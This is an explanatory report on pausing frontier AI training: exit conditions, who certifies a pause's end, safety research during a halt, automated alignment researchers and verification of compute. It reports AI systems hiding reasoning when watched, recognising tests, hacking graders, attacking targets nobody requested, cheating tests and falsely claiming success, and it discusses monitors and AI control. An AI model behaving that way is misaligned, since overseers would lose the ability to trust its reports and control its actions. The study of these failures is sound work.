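# What a pause in frontier AI training would accomplish, and who would certify that its work was done

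## What a pause is and why its purpose has to be stated

A pause in AI development, also called a moratorium, is a halt to some defined kind of work on AI systems, intended to end on a set date or when a condition is met. Most proposals concern frontier models, which are at or near the highest general capability yet reached. Supporters usually argue that a pause would give researchers time to work on alignment (getting a model's goals and behaviour to match what its developers and users intend) and governments time to write rules and set up agencies to enforce them. Tens of thousands of people have signed public appeals for a halt since 2023, and in 2026 some AI companies halted parts of their own training. An appeal for time leaves open what people would do with it, how anyone could tell that they had finished, and who would decide that training may resume.

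### The choices that define a pause

Two proposals for a pause can have little in common besides the name, because they can differ in what stops, who has to stop, how long the pause lasts and what ends it.

Deciding what a pause should stop is difficult because companies build a frontier model in stages. The first and most computation-heavy stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of data. Later comes reinforcement learning (RL), in which developers reward the model for success at tasks. The company may then use the model internally, for instance to write its own software, before releasing anything to customers. A company that stops pretraining can keep improving an existing model through RL, and a company that only delays a release may not have slowed its research at all. David Manheim, in *What's in a Pause?* (2023), suspected that laboratories in a voluntary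 six-month pause would carry on as before and just launch slightly later. Even a halt confined to training would have to specify which training it covers. John Villasenor, a fellow at the Brookings Institution who opposed a government moratorium, asked who would measure the size of an AI system and by what metric, and whether the halt would cover related techniques that let developers get powerful results from smaller systems.

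A pause may bind one company, every company in one country, or every developer in the world. Manheim argued that a company or country that stops alone has no way to make its promise credible and gives an advantage to the least responsible developers. He therefore wanted an agreement among countries and international corporations.

Length and ending are really one choice, and it produces three different things:

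- A pause that ends on a date. Training stops for, say, six months and then starts again, whatever has happened in between.
- A pause that ends on a condition. Training stays halted until something is true. That something is the exit condition, and the person or body whose finding that it is met allows training to resume is the certifier.
- A ban with no stated end. A government can still lift it, but the people who want it lifted have no agreed test to meet. They have to win the original argument over again.

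A pause could also end in stages. Regulators could relax it by raising the limit a step, for example to permit somewhat larger training runs, while keeping the rest of the pause in force. Terminating the pause would remove the limit altogether.

### What the two best-known appeals ask for

The idea of a pause became famous through *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and they asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly.

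The letter is fairly specific about the work. Laboratories and independent experts were to write a shared set of safety protocols for the design and development of advanced AI, which outside experts would audit and oversee. Researchers were to turn from building larger models to making existing ones more accurate, interpretable and robust. In parallel, developers and policymakers were to speed up a list of governance tasks:

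- regulatory authorities dedicated to AI
- tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power
- watermarking, to help tell real content from synthetic and to trace leaked models
- a system of auditing and certification
- liability for harm that AI causes
- public funding for technical safety research
- institutions to cope with economic and political disruption

The letter says much less about how to tell when the pause has done its work. It calls for protocols that would make any system following them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", and says developers should build powerful systems only once there is well-justified confidence that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. Either standard could serve as an exit condition, but the letter ties neither to the end of the pause. The only limit it states is "at least" six months, which is a minimum. It also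 doesn't name anyone to judge whether the work is done. It gives outside experts authority over the protocols but not over the restart, and the only group it mentions in connection with deciding such questions is "unelected tech leaders", whom it rules out.

Nine days later the Future of Life Institute tried to clarify some of this in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), where it dropped the words "at least" and asked for six months. It also conceded that the governance tasks would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". Together, these statements describe a pause that would end before its work was done. The institute partly answered this problem by saying that its central hope was for competing companies to use the time to coordinate, and that a pause could channel political will towards the slower tasks. That purpose is coherent but much more modest than safety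 beyond a reasonable doubt, so a pause that achieved it could still be judged a failure by the stricter standard.

The Future of Life Institute then published a policy brief, *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), in April. Its seven recommendations, listed in *FLI report* (Stein-Perlman, 2023), largely restate the governance tasks: mandatory outside audits, regulated access to computing power, national AI agencies, liability, protection against leaks, research funding, and standards for AI-generated content. None of these strictly requires a halt in training, since a legislature can found an agency while companies train models. But a halt could allow the agency to be in place before the next generation of models, and an advocate who wants a pause for that reason needs to say which of the seven recommendations have to come first.

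The second appeal, the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, is a single sentence, quoted in full in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026). It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" there is a broad scientific consensus that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and "strong public buy-in". The Statement reverses the first appeal's emphasis, setting a two-part test but giving no date and listing no work.

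The 2025 Statement also differs in scope. The 2023 letter set its limit relative to an existing model, and the institute suggested total training computation as a workable measure. The 2025 Statement's limit is superintelligence, which nobody had built. Hardin defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The paragraph introducing the Statement, as reprinted in Zvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, refers to systems that significantly outperform all humans on essentially all such tasks. Several generations of models may separate "most" from "essentially all", and a regulator would have to say in advance which training run would cross the line.

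The Statement makes scientists and the public the judges but names no body to count their views. It doesn't specify which scientists matter or how many can dissent before a consensus is no longer broad. Public buy-in is similarly undefined, as the poll that the institute released with the Statement illustrates. In that survey of Americans, 64% held that nobody should develop superintelligence until there is scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, took this to mean that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. But a person can decline to support unregulated development without having any view about a race. For a poll to help end a prohibition, somebody would need to set the question, the country and the required percentage in advance.

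The phrases "at least 6 months" and "not lifted before" in the two appeals set the earliest point at which a halt may end, but no point by which it must end.

### What happened after the letter

No halt followed. At the end of May 2023, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI on a Statement on AI Risk and Next Steps* (2023) said that there had been no hint of a pause or even a slowdown, and that if anything the pace had increased. The six months ended in September. By then the European Union had strengthened its draft AI law and the US Congress had held hearings, according to the institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). In the same piece, Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had signed the letter, complained that no new laws had passed and that nobody had found a way to guarantee that language models would behave ethically. This is weak evidence about what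 a real pause would have achieved, since nobody stopped and the incentives that a halt might have created never appeared. It does suggest that much of the letter's list would have been unfinished when the six months ended.

That same month a group of forecasters, activists and people concerned with the long-term future held an online debate about pausing AI. Scott Alexander's summary, *Pause For Thought* (2023), lists when to lift a pause among the main disagreements. All the participants thought AI was dangerous, and many had signed the letter, but the organisers could not find one person to argue for a simple six-month halt. The other positions Alexander distinguished imply different ways for a pause to end.

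Supporters of what Alexander called a surgical pause would stop just before AI becomes dangerous and wait for as long as their lead over less careful rivals allows. If Western laboratories were on the verge of dangerous AI and China were two years behind, the pause should last slightly less than two years. It would end then whether or not alignment research had succeeded. Supporters of a regulatory pause would wait until the social and political preparations are complete, for instance until a licensing agency exists. A third group expected models capable of fooling any regulator, or models too dangerous even to test, and wanted a total stop, though Alexander found it hard to imagine one working for more than a few years. Manheim proposed indefinite moratoria on particular types of dangerous model. International governance bodies would relax the rules domain by domain, as the safety experts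 taking part built a consensus that some class of system was safe enough. He also said that he could not support any concrete pause then proposed, partly because nobody had set clear criteria.

These are different plans. Suppose that two years into a halt the new agency is operating, the alignment tests are still unreliable, and the nearest rival is still a year behind. A supporter of the regulatory pause could say that the work is done. The surgical pause would have another year to run, and anyone who wanted a total stop because they feared deceptive models would have no reason to change their mind.

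### Why an unstated purpose matters

Time by itself does not make a model safer. Alexander objected that after the plain six-month pause, everyone would be roughly where they started, or somewhat worse off. Chips would have improved in the meantime, letting companies use the accumulated computing power all at once (a hardware overhang), and countries that had not paused would have caught up. He added that a large training run probably needs more than six months of preparation, so the pause might not delay the next model at all. He granted one real benefit, more time for alignment research. But setting only the length of a pause leaves the value of that time uncertain, because it depends on which research people do and whether they can do it without newer models to study.

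Leaving the purpose unstated also postpones a dispute among the pause's supporters. Alexander called the 2023 letter a compromise that nobody really supported, signed by people who wanted to back one or another of the positions it fell between. The signatories of the 2025 Statement may be even further apart. In the comments that Hardin collected, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio asks for AI systems "fundamentally incapable of harming people". Stuart Russell, another computer scientist, describes the proposal as a requirement for adequate safety measures rather than a ban or moratorium in the usual sense. Jon Wolfsthal, a former US national security official, would wait until developers and their funders know that the technology cannot escape human control, but these are the people others would least trust to certify it. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore calls superintelligent machines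 immoral and completely unnecessary, so it is hard to see what safety finding would satisfy him.

This vagueness can be useful. The 2023 letter had more than 27,000 signatures by early May 2023, and a letter with a precise exit condition would surely have had fewer. A broad coalition with no agreement on when a pause should end may draw more attention to a risk than a narrow one with a plan. But the lack of agreement becomes a problem if the pause happens. Villasenor predicted that as a six-month moratorium neared its end, some people would want to extend it, some to lift it and some to replace it with different rules, and that companies meanwhile could not sensibly plan their hiring or research. He was arguing against having a moratorium at all, but supporters who got one would face the same problems.

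If the certifier cannot decide, or if there is no certifier, a default rule determines whether training stays halted or resumes. Every pause has such a rule, even if nobody wrote it down. If a panel of experts splits evenly on whether the available tests could catch a model that was hiding its intentions, the same evidence can lead to either outcome, depending on how the pause is set to end. Under a pause that ends on a date, training resumes on schedule unless those who want more time get a new decision. Under a pause that ends on a condition, training stays halted, and the burden falls on those who want to resume.

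The same holds if nobody does the work. Training would have resumed after six months even if the agencies listed in the 2023 letter did not exist, at least by the institute's later account of the request. Manheim instead wanted countries to pass laws that would, from 2025, ban training or deploying any system larger than GPT-4 unless an international regulator had reviewed it. Under such a law, failing to create the regulator would prolong the halt.

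The effect of the default also depends on how strict the test is. If a standard like Bengio's is combined with a rule that training stays halted in case of doubt, the pause could become a permanent ban, because no one yet knows how to demonstrate that a capable model is incapable of harm. A pause that ends on a set date, with no test, only delays training. Whichever side the default favours also gains if the certifier never reaches a finding. Developers have little reason to hand over evidence that might extend a pause due to end automatically, while opponents of AI can keep asking for more studies if the halt continues by default.

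## Safety research to be done while training is halted

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) identifies three things that safe AI development needs, and a pause supplies only one of them, capability restraint. The other two are safety progress, the ability to develop a new level of capability safely, and risk evaluation, the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given development is. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar point in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he called for slower progress in capabilities and added that "we must make wise use of the time we gain".

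Researchers and companies mostly propose five kinds of technical work for a pause. Two of them, alignment training and security, would mainly make AI safer. The other three, interpretability, monitoring and the science of evaluation, would mainly help people evaluate its risks.

### The work items

Alignment training should produce a model that keeps behaving as intended in situations its training did not cover. This is hard because a model can learn to refuse a harmful request in plain words and still comply when a user wraps the request in a role-play. The deliverable is a training method, with evidence that its effect carries over to unfamiliar tasks and larger models and survives later training. Developers have part of this. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an AI agent that retrains language models with minimal human help. The agent reduced sycophancy (agreeing with users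 against the truth), political bias and compliance with some jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's safeguards). In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), similar agents found fixes that also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The study did not test whether the fixes last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is a serious gap because developers rely on reinforcement learning to make models good at their work. Researchers could fill this gap by training existing models further and retesting them.

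Interpretability means reading a model's internal computation. A finished tool would let a reviewer find out why a model acted as it did, or whether it has an undisclosed goal, reliably enough to change a decision about using the model. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists developers' ability to look inside a model among the factors that determine whether people lose control of it. So far, developers can find and edit some internal features. In the study by Chen and colleagues, for example, some agents countered jailbreaks partly by editing the internal direction that governs whether a model refuses. Reading a model's goals is much harder. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, classes internal probes as proxies for alignment, so somebody still has to judge how much a reading reveals about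 behaviour when the stakes are high. Researchers can do nearly all of this work on existing models if they have computing power and access to the weights (the numbers, set during training, that make up the model).

The third item is monitoring that does not depend on the chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers or acts. Developers now read that reasoning to catch misbehaviour, but *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (80,000 Hours, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model Astra wrote much less of it when told that someone was reading. The research should produce a monitor that catches dangerous behaviour even when the written reasoning leaves it out. OpenAI has suggested such a monitor as a milestone that developers should reach before going past a common limit. Partial versions already exist. Chen and colleagues used one that compared the code their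 agents wrote with the agents' own description. They also point to AI control, a line of research that tests monitoring schemes against models acting as saboteurs. All of this work can be done on existing models, although a more capable model may find ways around a monitor that no current model would find.

Developers need a science of evaluation that gives them tests that predict how a model behaves outside the test, with known error rates, and a sound way to combine the results. The field is a long way from that. The same 80,000 Hours piece reports that Astra could tell about half the time that it was in a test, so its good behaviour there may reveal little about its behaviour elsewhere. Bowkis and colleagues add that combining evidence is difficult even when each result is correct, because the errors are related. For example, three tests that each miss a deceptive model one time in ten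 would all miss it one time in a thousand if their errors were independent. But if all three rest on the same mistaken assumption, they could all miss it one time in ten, and a safety report that multiplied the error rates would understate the risk by a factor of a hundred.

Chen and colleagues propose several evaluation projects that would suit a pause. One is a method for estimating failures too rare to appear in ordinary testing. Another is a tool that takes a few transcripts of a newly discovered failure and generates a realistic test for it, which the model has trouble recognising as a test. They also suggest training a forecaster to predict the failures of one model generation from information available at the previous one. Researchers could build and check the forecaster using data from past generations, without training a new frontier model.

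Security covers both the weights and the environments in which models train. Anyone who steals the weights could go on training the model outside the pause. The security work should therefore produce protection that a capable attacker cannot get through. Anthropic gave better protection of the weights as one reason for postponing a pretraining run, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The company also reported fixing more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. That count doesn't measure how hard a theft would still be.

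A training environment is the setting in which a model practises tasks and collects rewards. It should contain the model and reward only what the developer wants. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) describes an incident in which such environments evidently failed. A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the grader that scored their performance. Repairing the environments is mostly engineering and requires no new model, and existing models can test the repairs by trying to break them.

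| Work item | Deliverable | Position in 2026 | Are existing models enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment training that holds in new situations | A method whose effect lasts on unfamiliar tasks, in larger models and through later training | Works on common failures that benchmarks can measure; persistence through heavy RL is unknown | For development, yes. Only a new model can confirm that the method holds on it |
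| Interpretability | A reliable reading of why a model acted and whether it hides a goal | Researchers can find and edit some internal features but cannot read goals dependably | Yes, for a long time |
| Monitoring without the chain of thought | A monitor that catches danger the written reasoning leaves out | Parts exist, such as code monitors; there is no accepted successor | Mostly; each new model calls for a recheck |
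| Science of evaluation | Tests with known error rates, and a sound way to combine them | Weak: a frontier model recognises about half its tests | Mostly; a new model would test the predictions |
| Security of weights and training environments | Protection against theft, and environments that contain agents and reward the right behaviour | Companies are repairing known weaknesses | Yes |

### Whether a halt would starve safety research

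Some in the safety field object that researchers need advanced models to study. *Pause For Thought* gives this as the reason supporters of a surgical pause want to stop so late. They think six months just before dangerous AI arrives would help alignment researchers more than six months years earlier. Ball reports that Amodei considers the 2023 letter premature because the models of that time could not act as coherent agents, deceive anyone or run cyberattacks. To Amodei, studying their alignment felt like trying to learn human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

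Newer models could help safety researchers in three ways. Researchers could study them for failures that weaker models are not capable of. Newer models can also do more of the research themselves, which is a reason to delay a pause until AI systems can speed up the safety work it is meant for. And researchers need a new model to test whether methods developed on earlier ones still work.

The need for new models to study is much weaker than it was in 2023, because existing models already fail in many of the ways that alignment researchers worry about. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own figures showing that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Even very small models are of some use. Chen and colleagues studied deception in a model with about two billion parameters, which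 lied when put under pressure. Amodei's comparison with bacteria therefore counts against a pause in 2023 but not against one beginning in late 2026, and he now wants capabilities to advance more slowly.

Supporters of a long halt also argue that the field has little to no understanding of how its systems work. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit, makes this case and argues that reaching the confidence needed to resume could take decades of dedicated research. If this is even roughly right, researchers could keep learning from existing models throughout any pause of a few months or years.

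But existing models may not teach researchers everything. OpenAI expects further gains in pretraining to bring transformative capabilities that nobody can name yet and that developers may not be testing for. Chen and colleagues similarly warn that some failures have no benchmark because they were too minor in weaker models to justify one, and that these could become dangerous in a stronger successor. Whether studying existing models is enough depends on how failures develop. Careful study gives fair warning if each generation shows mild forms of the next one's dangerous failures. If some failures appear only above a certain level of capability, researchers can't find them by studying models below that level, and those failures could do harm as soon as they can be studied.

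The objection is strongest for alignment training, which aims to control models that do not exist yet. It is very weak for security and interpretability. Researchers working on monitoring and the science of evaluation already face the hard problem with existing models, because Astra recognises tests and writes less when watched. If they cannot solve it on Astra, they have no reason to expect its successor to be easier. They would eventually want a new model to check their predictions, and regulators could allow one by relaxing the pause for a single training run.

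### An experiment with automated researchers

How long all this takes depends partly on how much of it AI systems can do. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, write that human researchers are the bottleneck in alignment, with far more promising directions than people to pursue them. They built AI agents that outperformed human researchers on one open problem, how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues, a project of Anthropic's fellows programme, extended the idea to ten failures:

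- sycophancy
- jailbreaks
- prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in the material a model processes)
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination
- social bias
- privacy violation
- reward hacking (exploiting the measure of success instead of doing the task)
- concealing uncertainty

For each failure, Chen and colleagues gave a small open-weight model to a team of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The team started from a literature survey that other agents had prepared. Each agent proposed a method and wrote it up as a short paper before seeing any result, so it could not invent the reasoning afterwards. A monitor read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied behaviour from a stronger model. If the code passed, the agent trained the small model for about half an hour on one GPU, and a separate program scored the result. The agents then shared their findings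 and tried again, repeating the cycle for up to 48 hours.

The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share closed = (new score − starting score) / (perfect score − starting score)

A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect, has closed half the gap. The agents worked on three to five benchmarks per failure and tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed. This is stricter than an ordinary average because a method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third has an average of 53% but a geometric mean of zero. The researchers disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following.

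According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For every failure, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to correct an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, before most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

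For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures. Each had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the search passed the best human score after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because people submitted one idea each time and could not revise it after a test, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts and so is more likely to reflect luck. The size of the agents' lead also depends on which human result is used. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, against an average of 20% for six human researchers, but that the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues propose that people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine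 what the agents find, rather than treating the exercise as a direct contest.

Other caveats matter just as much for a pause. The study covers only failures that benchmarks or automated audits can measure, and those measurements are proxies for how a model behaves in real use. The agents also broke the rules in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to get a luckier score. None of these attempts became a method that the researchers reported, but the agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection, and one that tried harder might succeed. The version on Anthropic's blog was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the later title drops "Reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterized failures.

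### How much work fits into a month

At 48 hours per run, one team of five agents could work through all ten failures in twenty days, and a company running ten teams in parallel could finish in two. Each run costs under $1,000 plus GPU time, at the study's figure of about $4 an hour per agent. A month is plenty for this kind of work, but it's hard to see why anyone would need a pause for it, since Chen and colleagues did it without one.

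Research on harder failures would go much more slowly. Chen and colleagues expect that some will appear only when a model works independently for days, and that researchers will need many long runs to observe them reliably. In the study, each agent made roughly one attempt every hour and a half, or about 450 a month. If each test took three days, the same agent would complete only ten a month. Extra computing power would let a company test more methods at once, but researchers would still have to wait three days for results before using them to design the next test. The agents also relied heavily on earlier human work. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals used one published technique, and removing the literature survey lowered the score from 29.4% to 20.7%, although each condition was run only once. Agents that are good at refining known methods may be less useful for a failure that nobody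 has described.

A more basic difficulty, according to Bowkis and colleagues, is that much of alignment research has no clear standard of success and human judgement of it is systematically flawed. One such task is deciding whether a set of experiments shows that the next model is safe. Agents that learn from human approval will tend to make the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch, and copies of one model will tend to share mistakes. Some of these will be unfamiliar to human researchers. An agent might, for example, name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. In other fields, later experiments expose such errors, but here they might not come to light until a misaligned model is already in use. A month of automated work could produce a large and convincing body of evidence that is wrong, and people would have to spend much of the pause checking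 it.

Automated researchers would still be available during a halt on training because they run on existing models. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* describes a ten-year pause that would rely on chips that can run models but cannot practically train them. Existing models would stay in use even under that pause, but alignment training needs chips that can train, so a pause of this type would have to leave researchers some.

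A halt on using new models would slow safety research more, because it could remove the most capable assistants. How much more is uncertain. Sonnet 5 did well on a model only slightly stronger than itself (the two scored 156 and 158 on an index of general capability), which is little evidence about what older models could do for a far more capable successor. A narrower rule avoids most of the delay. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic is trying out a waiting period in which researchers may not use a new model to improve the next generation for 14 days, but may use it for safety and security work once the company has confirmed that it is safe internally. Somebody then has to decide what counts as safety work, because some alignment research, such as training a model to follow instructions more faithfully, also makes a better product.

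### Research that continues, and the transfer of staff and computing power

A halt on large training runs leaves much capability research untouched. Engineers can still look for algorithms that get more capability from the same computing power. The Center for AI Safety's *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* describes this route to progress as open even without new data centres. Engineers can try each idea on a small model, keep the ones that work and use them all in the first large run after the halt. *Pause For Thought* suggested in 2023 that a pause might slow this research only very slightly, by leaving fewer big models on which to test new algorithms.

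In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates how much a pretraining halt would delay dangerous capabilities. He writes for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a much longer and broader pause. In the group's model, postponing a pretraining run by six weeks while other research continues delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true delay is a little longer. A 14-day waiting period on using new models for AI research has a bigger effect in the same model. It delays full automation of AI research by about two weeks, provided that a company maintains it for as long as AI is speeding up its own development. These forecasts depend on one group's assumptions and nobody has checked them against an actual halt, but it is plausible that a waiting period would have the bigger effect, because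 it restricts the research that a halt on pretraining leaves running.

Research that continues during a halt can also cancel out the safety gain. AI assistance may speed up capability work more than safety work, since capability researchers can usually measure success quickly. OpenAI considers it conceivable that AI will produce a rush of pretraining advances as soon as 2027, and doubts that alignment and monitoring would progress fast enough to make it safe to exploit those advances fully. If a halt covers only large training runs, a company could end it with better safety methods and a recipe for a model that those methods were not meant to handle.

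Moving capability researchers to safety work during a halt can add more safety research than the delay itself. A hypothetical company with 100 safety researchers halts pretraining for six weeks, which delays dangerous capabilities by three days and so adds 300 person-days of safety work. If the company also moves 100 capability researchers to safety for those six weeks, it adds another 4,200 person-days. Even if the newcomers are only a quarter as productive, they add the equivalent of 1,050 person-days, more than three times what the delay adds.

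The transfer also slows capability research if the people come from teams whose small experiments would otherwise continue. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes such a transfer for a company that pauses alone. The company would halt either its frontier training runs alone or both those runs and its small-scale capability research, and would move the staff to alignment and products. Halting both would slow capability research much more, because under a halt on frontier runs alone, anyone who is not moved can keep working on algorithms. Staff who move to products stop advancing capabilities but do not contribute to safety.

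A good pretraining engineer is not necessarily a good alignment researcher. Anthropic moved technical staff to safety work during its own delay. Such staff can probably contribute soonest to security, training environments and the software that runs evaluations, where the work resembles what they did before. They would help less with judging whether a body of evidence shows that a model is safe, which is where Bowkis and colleagues expect the worst errors. Few people have experience making these judgments, and a pause of a few weeks is too short to train more.

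Computing power is easier to redirect than people. Chips reserved for a postponed pretraining run could run the long tests of independent work that Chen and colleagues consider necessary for harder failures. But capability teams, if left to themselves, would have strong reason to use those chips for small experiments, which would speed up the algorithmic research that shortens the delay. A company that halts a large run without reassigning its computing power may therefore gain less time than the halt lasts.

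## Laws, institutions and defences to be prepared

AI companies can do most of the technical work themselves, with or without a pause. The other work proposed for a pause depends on legislatures, government agencies and diplomats. They would need a way to check who is training what, legal powers over dangerous models, and rules on incident reporting and liability. They would also have to prepare defences against AI-enabled attacks, plans for job losses, communication channels between governments, and some form of public deliberation.

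### Building the option to slow down

In the summer of 2026, two appeals from inside the AI industry asked for the means to slow AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. One of them, *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic's research institute published in June, presents evidence that AI systems do a growing share of AI development. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, who wrote it, argue that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier work so that alignment research and social institutions can keep up. They want systems that would let developers confirm that others around the world had stopped and that nobody was using a coordinated halt to get ahead in secret. If such systems existed, Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause, provided other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. Favaro and Clark add that a credible pause has to specify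 what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

In July, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", reprinted in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. It had 1,224 signatures when Zvi wrote and later passed 1,300. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. They say society may need to buy time to "address emerging risks, develop security measures, and strengthen oversight". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they do not call for a stop or a pause. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. By one rough count quoted by Zvi, about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff, with senior people well represented.

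In the 2023 letter, tracking large pools of computing power was one item on a list of work for the pause. The 2026 appeals imply that it has to come earlier. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the industry's leaders increasingly agree that a slowdown may be necessary but that no laboratory can risk slowing down alone. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, describes a game-theory analysis from MIT and Columbia in which rival firms can slow down successfully if they have trust and transparency. But if developers will stop only once they can see that their competitors have stopped, the tools for checking this must be built before the pause, either while training continues or during a narrower halt that one government can enforce by itself.

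Favaro and Clark acknowledge that a pause would be hard to verify. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, they use general-purpose equipment, and whoever secretly continues could take the lead. Countries have built verification regimes before, such as the one for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, but the infrastructure and trust took decades to build.

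Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute criticised the employees' letter for a different reason. In comments that Zvi reprints, he doubts that security measures or oversight would work against machines that can improve themselves beyond human intelligence. If he is right, verification is still worth building, because a long prohibition would need it too, but finishing most of the other work in this section would be no reason to let training resume.

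### What the Institute for Progress means by pacing

Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) examined the letter's reasoning in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, written for the Institute for Progress, a US think tank. They find real support for the claim that companies are getting closer to automating AI research, but are less sure how much this will speed up progress. The evidence on that conflicts. Anthropic's benchmarking suggests that its Mythos models began a faster trend, while the research group Epoch AI had seen no recent speedup as of August 2026. They therefore recommend preparations but no slowdown for now.

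The Institute for Progress also gives "pacing" an unusual meaning. Noahpinion, a blog that republished part of the analysis, introduces the word as intentionally slowing the development of AI capabilities, whereas the institute proposes an if-then rule. The government would identify which kinds of automated research carry severe risks and set thresholds for them. It would encourage any company that crossed a threshold to move staff and computing power out of that research, perhaps into spreading the use of existing AI, making models safer or strengthening society's defences. Capabilities might still improve much faster than they do today. Someone who wants a halt will find this weak, but unlike a plain halt on training runs, it settles where the resources go.

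The report's 23 recommendations had to pass five tests. Each should:

- target only activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible
- be cheap or useful even if the feared risks never appear
- avoid penalising cautious companies and countries
- avoid creating a regulator that somebody could misuse

Because of the third test, governments could start on nearly all of the recommendations without a pause. However, none of the 23 deals with liability for harm or with job losses.

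### The work and who would have to do it

**Verification.** The deliverable is a register of advanced chips, a list of the data centres big enough for frontier training, and a way to check what runs in them without exposing trade secrets. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, could compile the register from chipmakers' sales records. The Institute for Progress describes four ways to check the work itself:

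- meters that infer the type of work from signals such as power draw
- secure mechanisms built into the chips
- re-running a small sample of the computation to see whether it matches what the operator declared
- a trusted AI inspector that reads sensitive records, reports only whether the operator broke the agreement, and then wipes its memory

None of these is mature, and by optimistic counts barely 50 people in the world work on them. The institute wants a consortium to develop them, led jointly by industry and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre. The consortium would supply test hardware, build a pilot data centre and run a contest with prizes for teams that cheat on mock agreements without getting caught or prove that another team cheated. Intelligence agencies would have to look for undeclared data centres, because meters can't be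 installed in data centres that nobody knows about.

Until these methods work, an international agreement would probably depend on large-scale inspections or on shutting down data centres. This favours crude limits, because inspectors can confirm that a data centre is switched off much more easily than that it is doing only permitted safety research.

**Authority to test and block models.** Congress would have to pass a statute that lets an agency test a frontier model before release and hold it back based on published criteria. The government has already restricted models without such a statute. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6, according to Fortune (2026). A statute would let developers know in advance what evidence would get a model released. The Institute for Progress asks Congress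 to give CAISI at least $84 million a year and let it place staff inside AI companies and advise senior officials directly, but does not propose giving it power to block models. Congress would also need to decide whether an agency should audit or license developers.

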